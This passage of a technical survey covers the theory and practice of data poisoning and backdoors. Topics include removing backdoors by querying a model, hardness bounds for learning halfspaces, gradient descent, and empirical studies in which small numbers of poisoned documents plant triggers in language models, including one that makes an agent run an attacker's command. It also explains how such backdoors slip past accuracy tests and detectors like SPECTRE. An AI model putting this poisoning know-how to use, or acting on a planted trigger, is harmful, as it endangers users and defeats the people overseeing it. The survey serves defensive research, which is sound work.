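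The errors grow with d, although the number of queries does not. Typical points in high dimensions lie far from x, so extending the line magnifies small inaccuracies by a factor of up to 20d. With d = 1,000, an answer accurate to within 0.1 requires a model accurate to within 0.000005 on most inputs. If the noise in the true labels is harmless and some clean examples are available, a refined method reduces the factor to about d^0.9, ignoring constants, which is about 500 when d = 1,000.

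For polynomials of degree k, the defender needs k + 1 points on each line. A quadratic in d = 1,000 variables has about 500,000 coefficients, so learning it from scratch takes a lot of data, while this method makes only three queries per repetition. But the factor by which errors are magnified grows to about (dk²)^k, which is 16 million for this quadratic.

A third method produces an entire clean model for inputs made of random bits. If the bits are +1 or −1, every function of them is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of bits. The method works if every parity in the true function has a weight of at least some τ in absolute value. The defender finds all parities with large weights by querying the suspect model with Goldreich and Levin's 1989 algorithm. If the model is accurate enough, this list is the same whatever the attacker did. The defender then estimates the weights from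 clean examples, so nothing the attacker chose carries over to the new model.

"Accurate enough" means an error of at most (τ/12)². For a decision tree that asks at most three questions, τ is at least 1/4, so the suspect model can be wrong on up to 0.04 percent of inputs. The method saves the most time for trees of depth about log₂ d, because researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn some of these functions from random examples. But for these trees τ is only about 2/d. With d = 1,000, the model can be wrong on at most one input in 36 million, and checking that would take tens of millions of clean examples.

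Parities themselves are a much better case. A single parity has weight 1, so an error of up to 0.7 percent is acceptable. Parities on many bits appear infeasible to learn from noisy random examples, but a defender with an accurate suspect model and some clean examples can recover one in polynomial time. A suspect model can therefore be more useful than any realistic amount of additional data, because the defender can choose which inputs to query it on.

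These methods query the model and don't need access to its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the defender knows the input distribution and that the true labels have the right structure. Clean examples let the defender verify the model's accuracy. The attacker may control the model in any way, but not those examples.

The method cannot save work for all input distributions. Feldman proved in 2009 that, in distribution-free agnostic learning, querying the labeling function gives essentially no advantage over random examples. This result applies here because the suspect model might label every input correctly, in which case removing its supposed backdoor amounts to learning with queries. The method also needs structure in the labels. If the correct labels are independent coin flips, each query reveals one label and nothing about the others, so querying the model is no better than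 collecting clean examples.

### The four positions compared

The table compares what four defenders can do. The entries about poisoned labels refer to halfspaces.

| The defender has | What is impossible | Under which assumption | What is achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | A fast test for backdoors, for some training methods | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard; none for the 2026 theorem | Smoothing against small triggers; removal for linear and polynomial rules if the model is accurate and the input distribution known |
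| Weights and training data | The same test | The same | Repeating the contractor's computation, which does not expose tampered random numbers |
| Training data and a fresh training run | With poisoned labels: error OPT + ε in time polynomial in d and 1/ε for Gaussian inputs, or a fast guarantee much better than guessing for arbitrary inputs | LWE takes nearly exponential time | With honest data: an honest model. With poisoned data: error η + ε in time d^Õ(1/ε²) for Gaussian inputs |
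| Training data and a trusted clean sample | Removal that is cheaper than learning from scratch for every input distribution | None | Training on the clean sample alone if it is large enough; otherwise, removal for structured rules |

If the lattice assumption holds, a defender who inspects only the weights gains practically nothing by using a thousand times more computation to test for the Fourier-feature backdoor. A defender who trains on the poisoned data can improve accuracy with more computing time if the input distribution is known, although for Gaussian halfspaces, halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent in the running time. If the distribution is unknown, more computing time barely helps.

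The theorems about weights concern detection, while the bounds for data concern average error. A model with low average error may still fail on a rare trigger, so someone who retrains on poisoned data with the best known algorithm could still end up with a backdoored filter.

The 2022 theorem on Fourier features and the bound for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs both rely on continuous LWE. The theorem uses it to hide structure in the random numbers used for training, while the bound uses it to hide structure in the labels. The bound needs a stronger assumption, that LWE takes nearly exponential time to solve. The theorem only requires that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves the underlying lattice problems in the worst case. An algorithm that solved LWE in time 2^√r, where r is the length of the secret, would therefore weaken the halfspace bound but leave the theorem's backdoor undetectable.

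A polynomial-time algorithm for continuous LWE would make the Fourier-feature backdoor detectable and remove this evidence that fast halfspace learners don't exist. The backdoored deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues would remain just as hard to tell from honest ones, because that part of their theorem does not depend on computing power. If worst-case lattice problems also became easy, the proof that only the attacker can exploit the backdoor would no longer hold.

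## Do the bounds apply to networks trained by gradient descent?

A developer who retrains the spam filter will probably use a neural network and gradient descent, not polynomial regression. A lower bound for every efficient algorithm also applies to this case, but one for SQ algorithms applies only if the training run computes its gradients in certain ways.

### When a gradient is a statistical query

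In each step, gradient descent takes a batch of b examples. For every weight, it computes how a small change would affect the loss on each example, averages these effects over the batch, and adjusts the weight to lower the loss. If each batch is a fresh random sample, the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

For each weight, the gradient is an average over the batch of a function of a single example. When the batch is large, this approximates the function's average over the distribution, which is what an SQ oracle returns. With a batch of one, the update depends on one particular example, and a suitably designed network can store that example in its weights.

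Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, determined which batch sizes give SGD this extra power. The answer depends on the numerical precision ρ. They cut off each gradient entry at −1 and 1 and round it to a multiple of ρ. For a network with p weights trained for T steps, they proved two results:

- If bρ² is at least 128·ln(4Tp/δ), an SQ algorithm with Tp queries of tolerance ρ/8 can match the training run, with at most δ of additional loss. (The constant 128 comes from the proof.)
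- If bρ is below 1/8, then for every efficient learning algorithm there is a network of polynomial size that imitates it when trained by SGD.

In the first case, the rounding error is larger than the difference between the batch average and the true average, so an SQ oracle's answers could serve as the gradients. In the second case, the rounding error is small enough to recover exact counts, because the share of messages in a batch that contain a given word is always a multiple of 1/b. The training run can count the messages with a certain label, then those that also contain a certain word, and keep adding conditions until only one message in the batch matches. It can then recover the rest of that message. For messages with 1,000 yes-or-no features, this takes at most about 20,000 steps per message on average. The rest of the network runs the learning algorithm on the collected messages.

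For a network with a million weights, trained for 100,000 steps with ρ = 1/256 and δ = 0.01, the first result applies only to batches of at least 263 million examples. At that size, an SQ algorithm with 10^11 queries of tolerance 1/2,048 can match the training run, so the run must fail on any problem that requires more queries or a finer tolerance. The second result applies to batches of up to 31 examples, although the imitating network may have to be larger and train for longer. Neither result applies to a common batch size such as 256. Coarser rounding would not change this, because even with ρ = 1, the first result requires batches of about 4,000.

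Developers usually reuse a fixed training set instead of drawing fresh examples for each step. If every step uses all m examples, imitation is possible when ρ is below 1/(8m), or 1/80,000 for the 10,000 messages. The known proof that training stays within SQ power needs far more data than before, about 3 × 10^19 examples for this network. After the first step, the weights depend on the sample, so later gradients can reflect accidental features of that sample.

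| Training method | SQ bounds | LWE-based bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh batches, bρ² at least 128·ln(4Tp/δ) | Apply | Apply if LWE is hard |
| Fresh batches, bρ below 1/8 | Some networks escape them | Apply if LWE is hard |
| Fresh batches of intermediate size | Unknown | Apply if LWE is hard |
| Same m examples in every step, mρ below 1/8 | Some networks escape them | Apply if LWE is hard |

The last column is the same in every row because training a network of polynomial size for polynomially many steps is itself an efficient algorithm. If LWE takes nearly exponential time, training a network cannot achieve error OPT + ε on Gaussian halfspaces in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, whatever the architecture, batch size or optimizer.

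### Plain SGD on ordinary networks

Abbe and colleagues stress that the initial weights of the imitating networks have to encode the algorithm being imitated. The networks people train don't start that way, so the SQ bounds might still apply to them, even with small batches.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, warn that SQ bounds can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the label equals one of d random bits, and the learner must find which one. SGD on a simple two-layer network does this in about log d steps. But an SQ algorithm needs about τ²d/2 queries if each query returns a whole gradient vector with an error of length up to τ. The SQ model allows errors that hide the relevant bit, whereas real sampling errors are spread over all the bits.

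Barzilai and Shamir therefore prove bounds for SGD directly, without an SQ oracle. They study training on one example at a time, with Gaussian inputs and a loss that falls as the correlation between the network's output and the label rises. In their first application, the label is sin(u·x) for an unknown vector u of length √d. This label function is a smooth version of the alternating stripes in the LWE reduction. If d is large enough and the learning rate is at most 1/d, a two-layer network makes almost no progress for e^(d^(1/3)) steps. This is only about 22,000 steps for d = 1,000, but 2 × 10^17 for d = 64,000.

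Unless the weights already point roughly along u, the average gradient is exponentially small and the updates are almost entirely noise. Each neuron's weights then follow something close to a random walk, which in high dimensions stays nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction.

The second application is closer to the hard cases for agnostic learning. If the labels depend on one direction and are uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below k, plain SGD needs about d^(k−1) steps. In the SQ bound for Gaussian halfspaces, the striped labels that change sign at 0 and ±1.18 have k = 3. For a smoothed version of them, the bound is about d² steps, or a million for d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With more stripes, the exponent grows as it does in the SQ bounds. So plain SGD is slow on the kind of data that SQ theory predicts is hard, even with a batch size of one.

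These results depend on the details of training. Barzilai and Shamir note that reusing batches or transforming the labels can beat the second bound. They also extend this bound to deep networks, but only if no rare examples produce unusually large gradients.

Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, study learners that must succeed on every input distribution. They prove that if large-batch, low-precision SGD can learn every function in a class in this sense, then a weighted sum of polynomially many random features (functions fixed before training) can approximate almost all functions in the class. In this setting, training the hidden layers adds little to what the network can learn, even when all labels are correct.

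### Convex losses and wrong labels

The number of mistakes changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and gradient descent has to minimize a surrogate loss instead. If the surrogate is convex, gradient descent can find its minimum, but an attacker can exploit the way the surrogate penalizes mistakes.

*Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) constructs a single pattern of label noise that defeats every convex loss. The attacker flips the labels of examples far from the origin. A convex penalty keeps growing as an example moves farther onto the wrong side of the boundary, so these few examples strongly affect the weights. The table gives lower bounds on the resulting error, ignoring constants.

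| Clean inputs | Error from minimizing any convex loss | Value at OPT = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | OPT·√log(1/OPT) | 0.0026 |
| Log-concave (worst case) | OPT·log(1/OPT) | 0.0069 |
| Heavy-tailed, density falling like 1/r^(2+s) in two-dimensional projections (worst case) | OPT^(1−1/s) | 0.01 for s = 3 |

The logistic loss, a standard choice in practice, can do much worse. In *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) found a well-behaved distribution on which the minimizer of the logistic loss has error of order √OPT, or about 0.03 at OPT = 0.001. This matches the guarantee in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* (2020), up to logarithmic factors. Ji and colleagues also show that adding a convex optimization step with the hinge loss reduces the error to order OPT, again up to logarithmic factors.

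Diakonikolas and colleagues remove the logarithms by giving up convexity. They replace the growing penalty with an S-shaped one,

1/(1 + exp(y·(w·x)/σ)), with w of length 1,

which never exceeds 1, however far away the example is. SGD on this loss reaches error O(OPT) + ε with about d/ε⁴ examples, or 10 million for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. The guarantee covers halfspaces through the origin when the inputs have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction, and well-behaved two-dimensional projections. Specifically, the density of each projection must be bounded, stay above some constant near the origin, and fall off fast enough farther out. The width σ must be at least a large multiple of OPT. If it is too small, only examples near the boundary matter, and the attacker may have mislabeled all of those.

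For Gaussian inputs, the main lemma in the proof gives an error of about two billion times OPT. The O(OPT) bound therefore shows how the error scales as OPT shrinks, but it guarantees nothing at realistic noise rates.

*Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, November 2026) extended the O(OPT) + ε guarantee to halfspaces with any threshold and to all log-concave input distributions. SGD on the same S-shaped loss is only one part of its algorithm. If one label is rare, the algorithm first finds a region where both labels are common by robustly estimating the mean and covariance of the rarer class.

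### Networks trained on wrong labels

The results so far in this setting concern halfspaces. *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves guarantees for networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs. A leaky ReLU outputs z for positive z and αz for negative z, with α between 0 and 1. The hidden layer can have any width and any initial weights, while the output weights stay fixed. Each SGD step uses one fresh example, and the learning rate is at most 1/d for d-dimensional inputs with variance 1 in every direction.

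Their guarantees compare the network with the best halfspace through the origin. Both require that the probability of large values falls at least exponentially along every direction:

- If the density of the inputs along every direction is bounded, as for Gaussian and other log-concave inputs with variance 1, the error is of order √OPT after about d/OPT³ steps.
- If every input is at least a distance γ₀ from the best halfspace's boundary, the error is of order OPT/γ₀ after about d/(γ₀²·OPT²) steps.

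These rates ignore constants and logarithms. Both hold in expectation, and for some step during training, not necessarily the last.

The proof resembles the classic analysis of the perceptron. While the error is high, the component of the weights aligned with the best halfspace grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the total length of the weights grows only like the square root of the number of steps. Since a component can't be longer than the whole, the error can't stay high for long. This argument doesn't depend on the network's width, so even a network large enough to memorize wrong labels has low error at some point during training.

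At OPT = 0.01 and d = 1,000, training under the first guarantee takes about a billion steps to reach an error of order 0.1. Averaging y·x, the simple method that Kalai and colleagues analyzed, has an error of order 0.02. For Gaussian inputs, the constants in the explicit bound for networks keep it above 10 percent unless OPT is below about one in 80,000, even in the most favorable case, α = 1. The network is linear when α = 1, so Ji and colleagues' example suggests that training it to convergence cannot generally improve on √OPT.

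The second guarantee assumes nothing about the input distribution beyond the tail condition and the margin γ₀. It is consistent with the LWE-based bounds for arbitrary inputs only if many inputs in those hard cases lie very close to the boundary. A margin can also help when the loss is convex. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) minimizes hinge loss to learn halfspaces with few nonzero weights, at a noise rate that does not have to shrink with the target error. But its theorem for label noise allows a rate of at most 2^−32, or about one wrong label in four billion.

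*Deep lifts* (2026) studies a network drawn at random from all those that fit the training labels closely. The attacker may shift a limited number of labels by a bounded amount after seeing the inputs. If a small network can approximate the true function, even a large network drawn this way predicts well despite fitting the wrong labels, with an error that grows with the share of corrupted labels. The result does not cover gradient descent, and drawing random weights until they fit the data would take far too long.

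### Forged inputs

All the guarantees for SGD above assume clean inputs. If an attacker can forge inputs as well as labels, minimizing a convex loss can fail completely. For example, suppose clean inputs are Gaussian in d = 1,000 dimensions and the true label is the sign of v·x. The attacker controls 5 percent of the sample and places all the forged inputs at 32v, which is about as long as a typical clean input, with the label −1.

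By symmetry, the loss has a minimizer of the form a·v for some number a. Increasing a slightly from 0 lowers the loss on clean examples in proportion to 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, where 0.80 is the average of |v·x|, and raises the loss on forged examples in proportion to 0.05 × 32 = 1.6. The total loss is therefore rising at a = 0, and because it is convex, its minimum is at a negative a. The resulting classifier is wrong on every clean input, with both the logistic and the hinge loss, however much data the developer collects.

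The spectral filter would detect this attack from the large variance along v, so a developer could filter the inputs before training. The S-shaped loss also limits the damage, because each forged example adds at most 1 to the total penalty. When σ is small, the true halfspace has a much lower loss than its reverse. But Diakonikolas and colleagues' proof that SGD finds a good halfspace applies only when the labels alone are corrupted.

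## What do the bounds say about poisoning attacks on deep networks?

Developers can learn only a limited amount from the bounds about attacks on deep networks. All the guarantees so far, for both networks and halfspaces, limit how often the learned function is wrong on clean inputs, but a backdoor causes errors on inputs that contain the attacker's trigger. Real data may also look nothing like the hard instances in the proofs.

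### A backdoor within the error limit

In the backdoor attack on the spam filter, all 500 forgeries are advertisements that contain an odd phrase and are labeled "genuine". Suppose that honest senders use the phrase in one message in a million. A filter that lets through every message with the phrase and classifies all other mail correctly has an error of at most 0.000001 on clean mail. The best guarantee, η + ε, allows an error of 0.06 when ε is 0.01, so the filter meets the guarantee even though it lets through every advertisement with the phrase.

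More computing time would not help. If the phrase is one of the d features, a halfspace can give it a large negative weight. It then labels all 500 forgeries genuine, and the labels of messages without the phrase don't change. This halfspace probably makes no mistakes on the training sample, while the true halfspace makes 500, so given enough data, ERM would return a filter with the backdoor.

A smaller ε would not help either, because a guarantee of η + ε still allows failure on any set of inputs that makes up less than an η share of clean mail. It would protect messages with the phrase only if their share of clean mail were larger than the forgeries' share of the training set.

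### The number of poisoned documents and their share

An attack on a language model can succeed by poisoning only a tiny share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

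Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Souly and colleagues also found that in fine-tuning, a fixed number of poisoned examples worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

This fits poorly with a theory expressed entirely in terms of η. If the attacker's 250 documents stay the same while the clean data grow, η shrinks and every guarantee about average error improves, but the backdoor works just as well. It also fits poorly with the view of gradient descent as an SQ method. Poison at a share of 0.00016 percent changes the average of any query by at most 0.0000032. An oracle with a coarser tolerance could answer as if the data were clean, so an SQ learner might never pick up the backdoor that the networks learned.

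Average quality does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with much larger amounts of poison and found that perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of η. They prove that this power would normally be 2 if the loss were smooth around the best clean model, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. They measured powers that were not whole numbers and suggest heavy-tailed data as the reason. They did not measure triggered behavior.

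Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a more harmful behavior, an agent running a command chosen by the attacker. Poison made up 0.1 percent of the 100 billion pretraining tokens, and all later training data were clean. In 32 attempts per prompt, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once on 92.7 percent of prompts with the trigger. It never did so on a standard set of clean prompts. Before the later training, poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 percent for a clean one, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

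However, 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. In a single run with a different trigger, 2,500 documents made the attack work on only 1.4 percent of prompts, compared with 10.5 percent at the full dose. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on another model with 4 billion parameters, which never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the training set. Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training set, but the required number was higher.

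### Attacks on a single test input

Some learning theory does measure failure on a particular input. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the clean sample and one test example drawn from the same distribution. The attacker then changes up to an η share of the sample to make the learner wrong on that example.

If some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error under a targeted attack is of order η times the VC dimension, according to a 2022 result the paper cites. For halfspaces with d = 1,000, that is about 1,000η, compared with 2η for average error. The targeted error is so much larger because the attacker can use all the corrupted examples against one target. For example, if the mail consists of 1,000 equally common standard messages, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten copies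 of each, so the attacker can relabel every copy of the target by changing only 0.1 percent of the sample.

When no function fits perfectly, Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the best possible excess error is of order √(VC dimension × η), up to logarithmic factors. The learner has to make random choices to achieve this. Suppose honest labelers call a borderline newsletter spam 50.5 percent of the time. An attacker who can flip 1 percent of its labels can always make the wrong answer the majority, so a learner that follows the majority is almost always wrong. A randomized learner can gradually raise its probability of answering "spam" as the share of spam labels goes from 1/2 − √η to 1/2 + √η. An attacker who shifts the share by η then changes that probability by only about √η. The general method picks a function at random, and a function's probability of being picked falls exponentially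 with the number of mistakes it makes on the sample. A modified version works even if the attacker sees the random choices in advance.

These rates give little information about large networks. If the VC dimension of the 13-billion-parameter model is at least its number of parameters, then multiplying it by 0.00016 percent gives more than 20,000, so the theorem places no limit on the error. The theorem also assumes that the test example comes from the clean distribution, and an input with a trigger usually does not. However, the theorem's attacker can prepare a different poisoned sample for each target, while a backdoor has to work on many inputs after one training run.

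*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyzes backdoor triggers directly, for regularized linear models trained on data from a mixture of Gaussians. A more conspicuous trigger makes the poisoned examples easier to fit, which can reduce their influence on the model, while a faint one may have too little effect. According to the paper, no precise theory of backdoors in high-dimensional data existed before it.

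### Do the features of a network look like the hard instances?

In the hidden-direction problem, the data are Gaussian except along one direction, and the poison leaves the low-order moments unchanged. Researchers compare this problem with a real network by looking at the network's features, which are the numbers a middle layer computes for each input.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) found that poison changes low-order averages of a deep network's features. In experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels, as few as 250 altered images made a network misclassify more than 90 percent of test images that carried the trigger. But the altered images also detectably changed the covariance of the features. The defense removes images that lie far out along the direction of largest variance, much like the spectral filter for means.

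This fails when clean features vary more along some other direction than along the one that separates the poisoned images. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) therefore used a robust estimate of the clean covariance to rescale the features so that clean images would have equal variance in every direction. They then removed the images that stood out and retrained the network. For attacks with 250 poisoned images, the table shows how often the trigger worked after retraining.

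| Trigger | No defense | 2018 defense | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altered pixel | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| Two pixels, in separate groups of training images | 88.8% | 81.7% | 0.2% |
| Three pixels, in separate groups | 90.8% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Faint periodic pattern | 96.1% | 96.8% | 0.1% |

The robust estimator is essential. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out that rescaling with the ordinary covariance of all the data makes the variance equal in every direction, including the direction of the poison. The defender would then face the hidden-direction problem again, because a method that checks only variances could not detect the poisoned direction.

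The guarantee for the robust estimator assumes Gaussian data and at least d² examples. Each image here has a feature vector of 4,096 numbers, so d² is about 17 million, but each label has only 5,000 images. Hayase and colleagues therefore had to reduce the features to a few dozen dimensions first. One attack required at most 55 dimensions and another at least 85, so no fixed number worked for both. They found a way to choose the number automatically, but the resulting method has no proven guarantee.

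Later tests of SPECTRE were much less favorable. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested it on CIFAR-10 with a different network and six attacks. In one case, SPECTRE raised accuracy on images with the trigger only from 19.9 to 20.2 percent, while accuracy on clean images was about 87 percent. Its best result was 80.7 percent, against an attack so weak that accuracy was 75.6 percent without a defense. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found that SPECTRE worked in only some cases on photographs of house numbers and could not separate poisoned from clean data on CIFAR-10.

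The SQ bounds did not predict the early success or the later failures. Hayase and colleagues report that clean features can be heavy-tailed along some directions, so they are not Gaussian, and that none of the attacks they tried was designed to match moments. Theory and practice clearly agree only on the shortage of examples.

### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats and kept the label "cat". Networks trained on these photographs tended to classify other animals in hats as cats. Every image was plausible and correctly labeled, so the same dataset could have arisen without an attack if photographers had chosen to photograph cats in hats. Unmodified data can have the same effect, since adding a tennis ball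 to a photograph is enough to make a network trained on the standard ImageNet dataset predict "tennis ball".

In the lower bounds, the clean data are Gaussian, so the defender knows what they look like and often lacks only computing time. When the data are photographs or email, the defender lacks both computing time and knowledge of what clean data look like, and no amount of computing can supply that knowledge.

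Every detection method therefore relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Some rely on poisoned examples forming a separate group in the network's features, others on the trigger being small or the poison hurting accuracy on clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the network's output on examples that have it. If an attack violates this assumption, some natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's.

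To estimate these effects, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. Finding the group of examples with the strongest mutual influence is NP-hard, and a commercial solver took several days on a single instance, but a simple local search from many random starting points worked well. After they removed the 10 or 20 percent of examples with the highest scores, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 83 and 85 percent in all eight settings.

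### Training on separate parts and voting

One family of defenses comes with a guarantee for each prediction. The developer assigns each training example to a group by a rule that depends only on that example, trains a separate model on each group, and lets the models vote. Adding or deleting one example can change only one vote, so if the winning answer has at least 2k + 1 more votes than the runner-up, k such changes cannot alter the result. This argument doesn't require the examples to be independent, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to networks of linked data.

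The certificate applies to each individual input, so unlike a bound on average error, it also covers inputs with a trigger. But with 100 parts of 100 messages each, even a unanimous vote withstands only 49 changes. Replacing a message can affect two parts, the one that loses the original and the one that gains the forgery, so the vote is guaranteed to withstand only 24 replacements. To withstand 500 replacements, the developer would need at least 2,001 parts, with about five messages in each.

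By the same arithmetic, a developer would need at least 501 models that all agree to withstand the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues. Each model would get about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens, enough at 20 tokens per parameter for 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

This counting assumes that one altered example can always change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead compute how many labels an attacker would have to flip in each part. On CIFAR-10 with only 10 parts, half of the correctly classified test images provably withstand 219 flipped labels, while counting votes alone could certify at most five. With 1,000 parts the figure drops to 173, so finer division can make the guarantee worse. A single model trained on all the data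 keeps some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2 percent of the training labels. These results hold exactly only for infinitely wide networks, and they assume that the attacker changes only the labels, which excludes most triggers.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend voting to language models. Text is harder to certify because one changed word affects the votes on all later words. They therefore also certify the weaker property that an attacker cannot make the model produce one specific harmful output. For agents that call software tools, this guarantee holds when the attacker changes up to 0.5 percent of the dataset. In tests with backdoor attacks, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48 percent to below 6 percent. But every model in the ensemble has to run to produce an answer, and Ghitu and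 Wicker consider the resulting delay an unsolved problem.

Khaddaj and colleagues point out that voting has its own assumption, that the features that matter for accuracy are common enough to appear in most of the parts. A rare but legitimate kind of message is outvoted, just as a rare trigger is, because it appears in too few of them.

### Two readings of the bounds

The lower bounds can be read as a warning against general guarantees. SPECTRE removed practically every backdoor in the 2021 tests but failed on the same image collection two years later. The theory gives a reason to expect such reversals. Even if a developer knew that the clean data were exactly Gaussian, which is far more than real developers know, some poisoned samples would pass every fast SQ test. A proof that a fast filter stops all attacks would need an assumption that excludes such samples.

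On the other reading, the bounds are too pessimistic to guide practice. In the hard instances for Gaussian halfspaces, nearly half the labels are wrong, while the attacks on language models use a tiny share of the data. Local search did well on a problem that is NP-hard in the worst case. Poison also works only if it influences the network, and defenders can look for that influence. *SilentCall* describes a narrow range in which the attack works. Too few poisoned examples have no effect, but if poisoned examples outnumber benign ones, the behavior appears without the trigger and is easy to notice.

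It is fair to complain that the bounds are too pessimistic as numerical estimates, since no theorem here predicts how many forged messages a particular filter can tolerate. They are still a warning to anyone who wants to promise protection against every attack. For backdoors, however, computing time may not be the main obstacle. A fast algorithm for ERM would overturn many of the lower bounds, but the filter it trained would still let through advertisements that contain the attacker's phrase.
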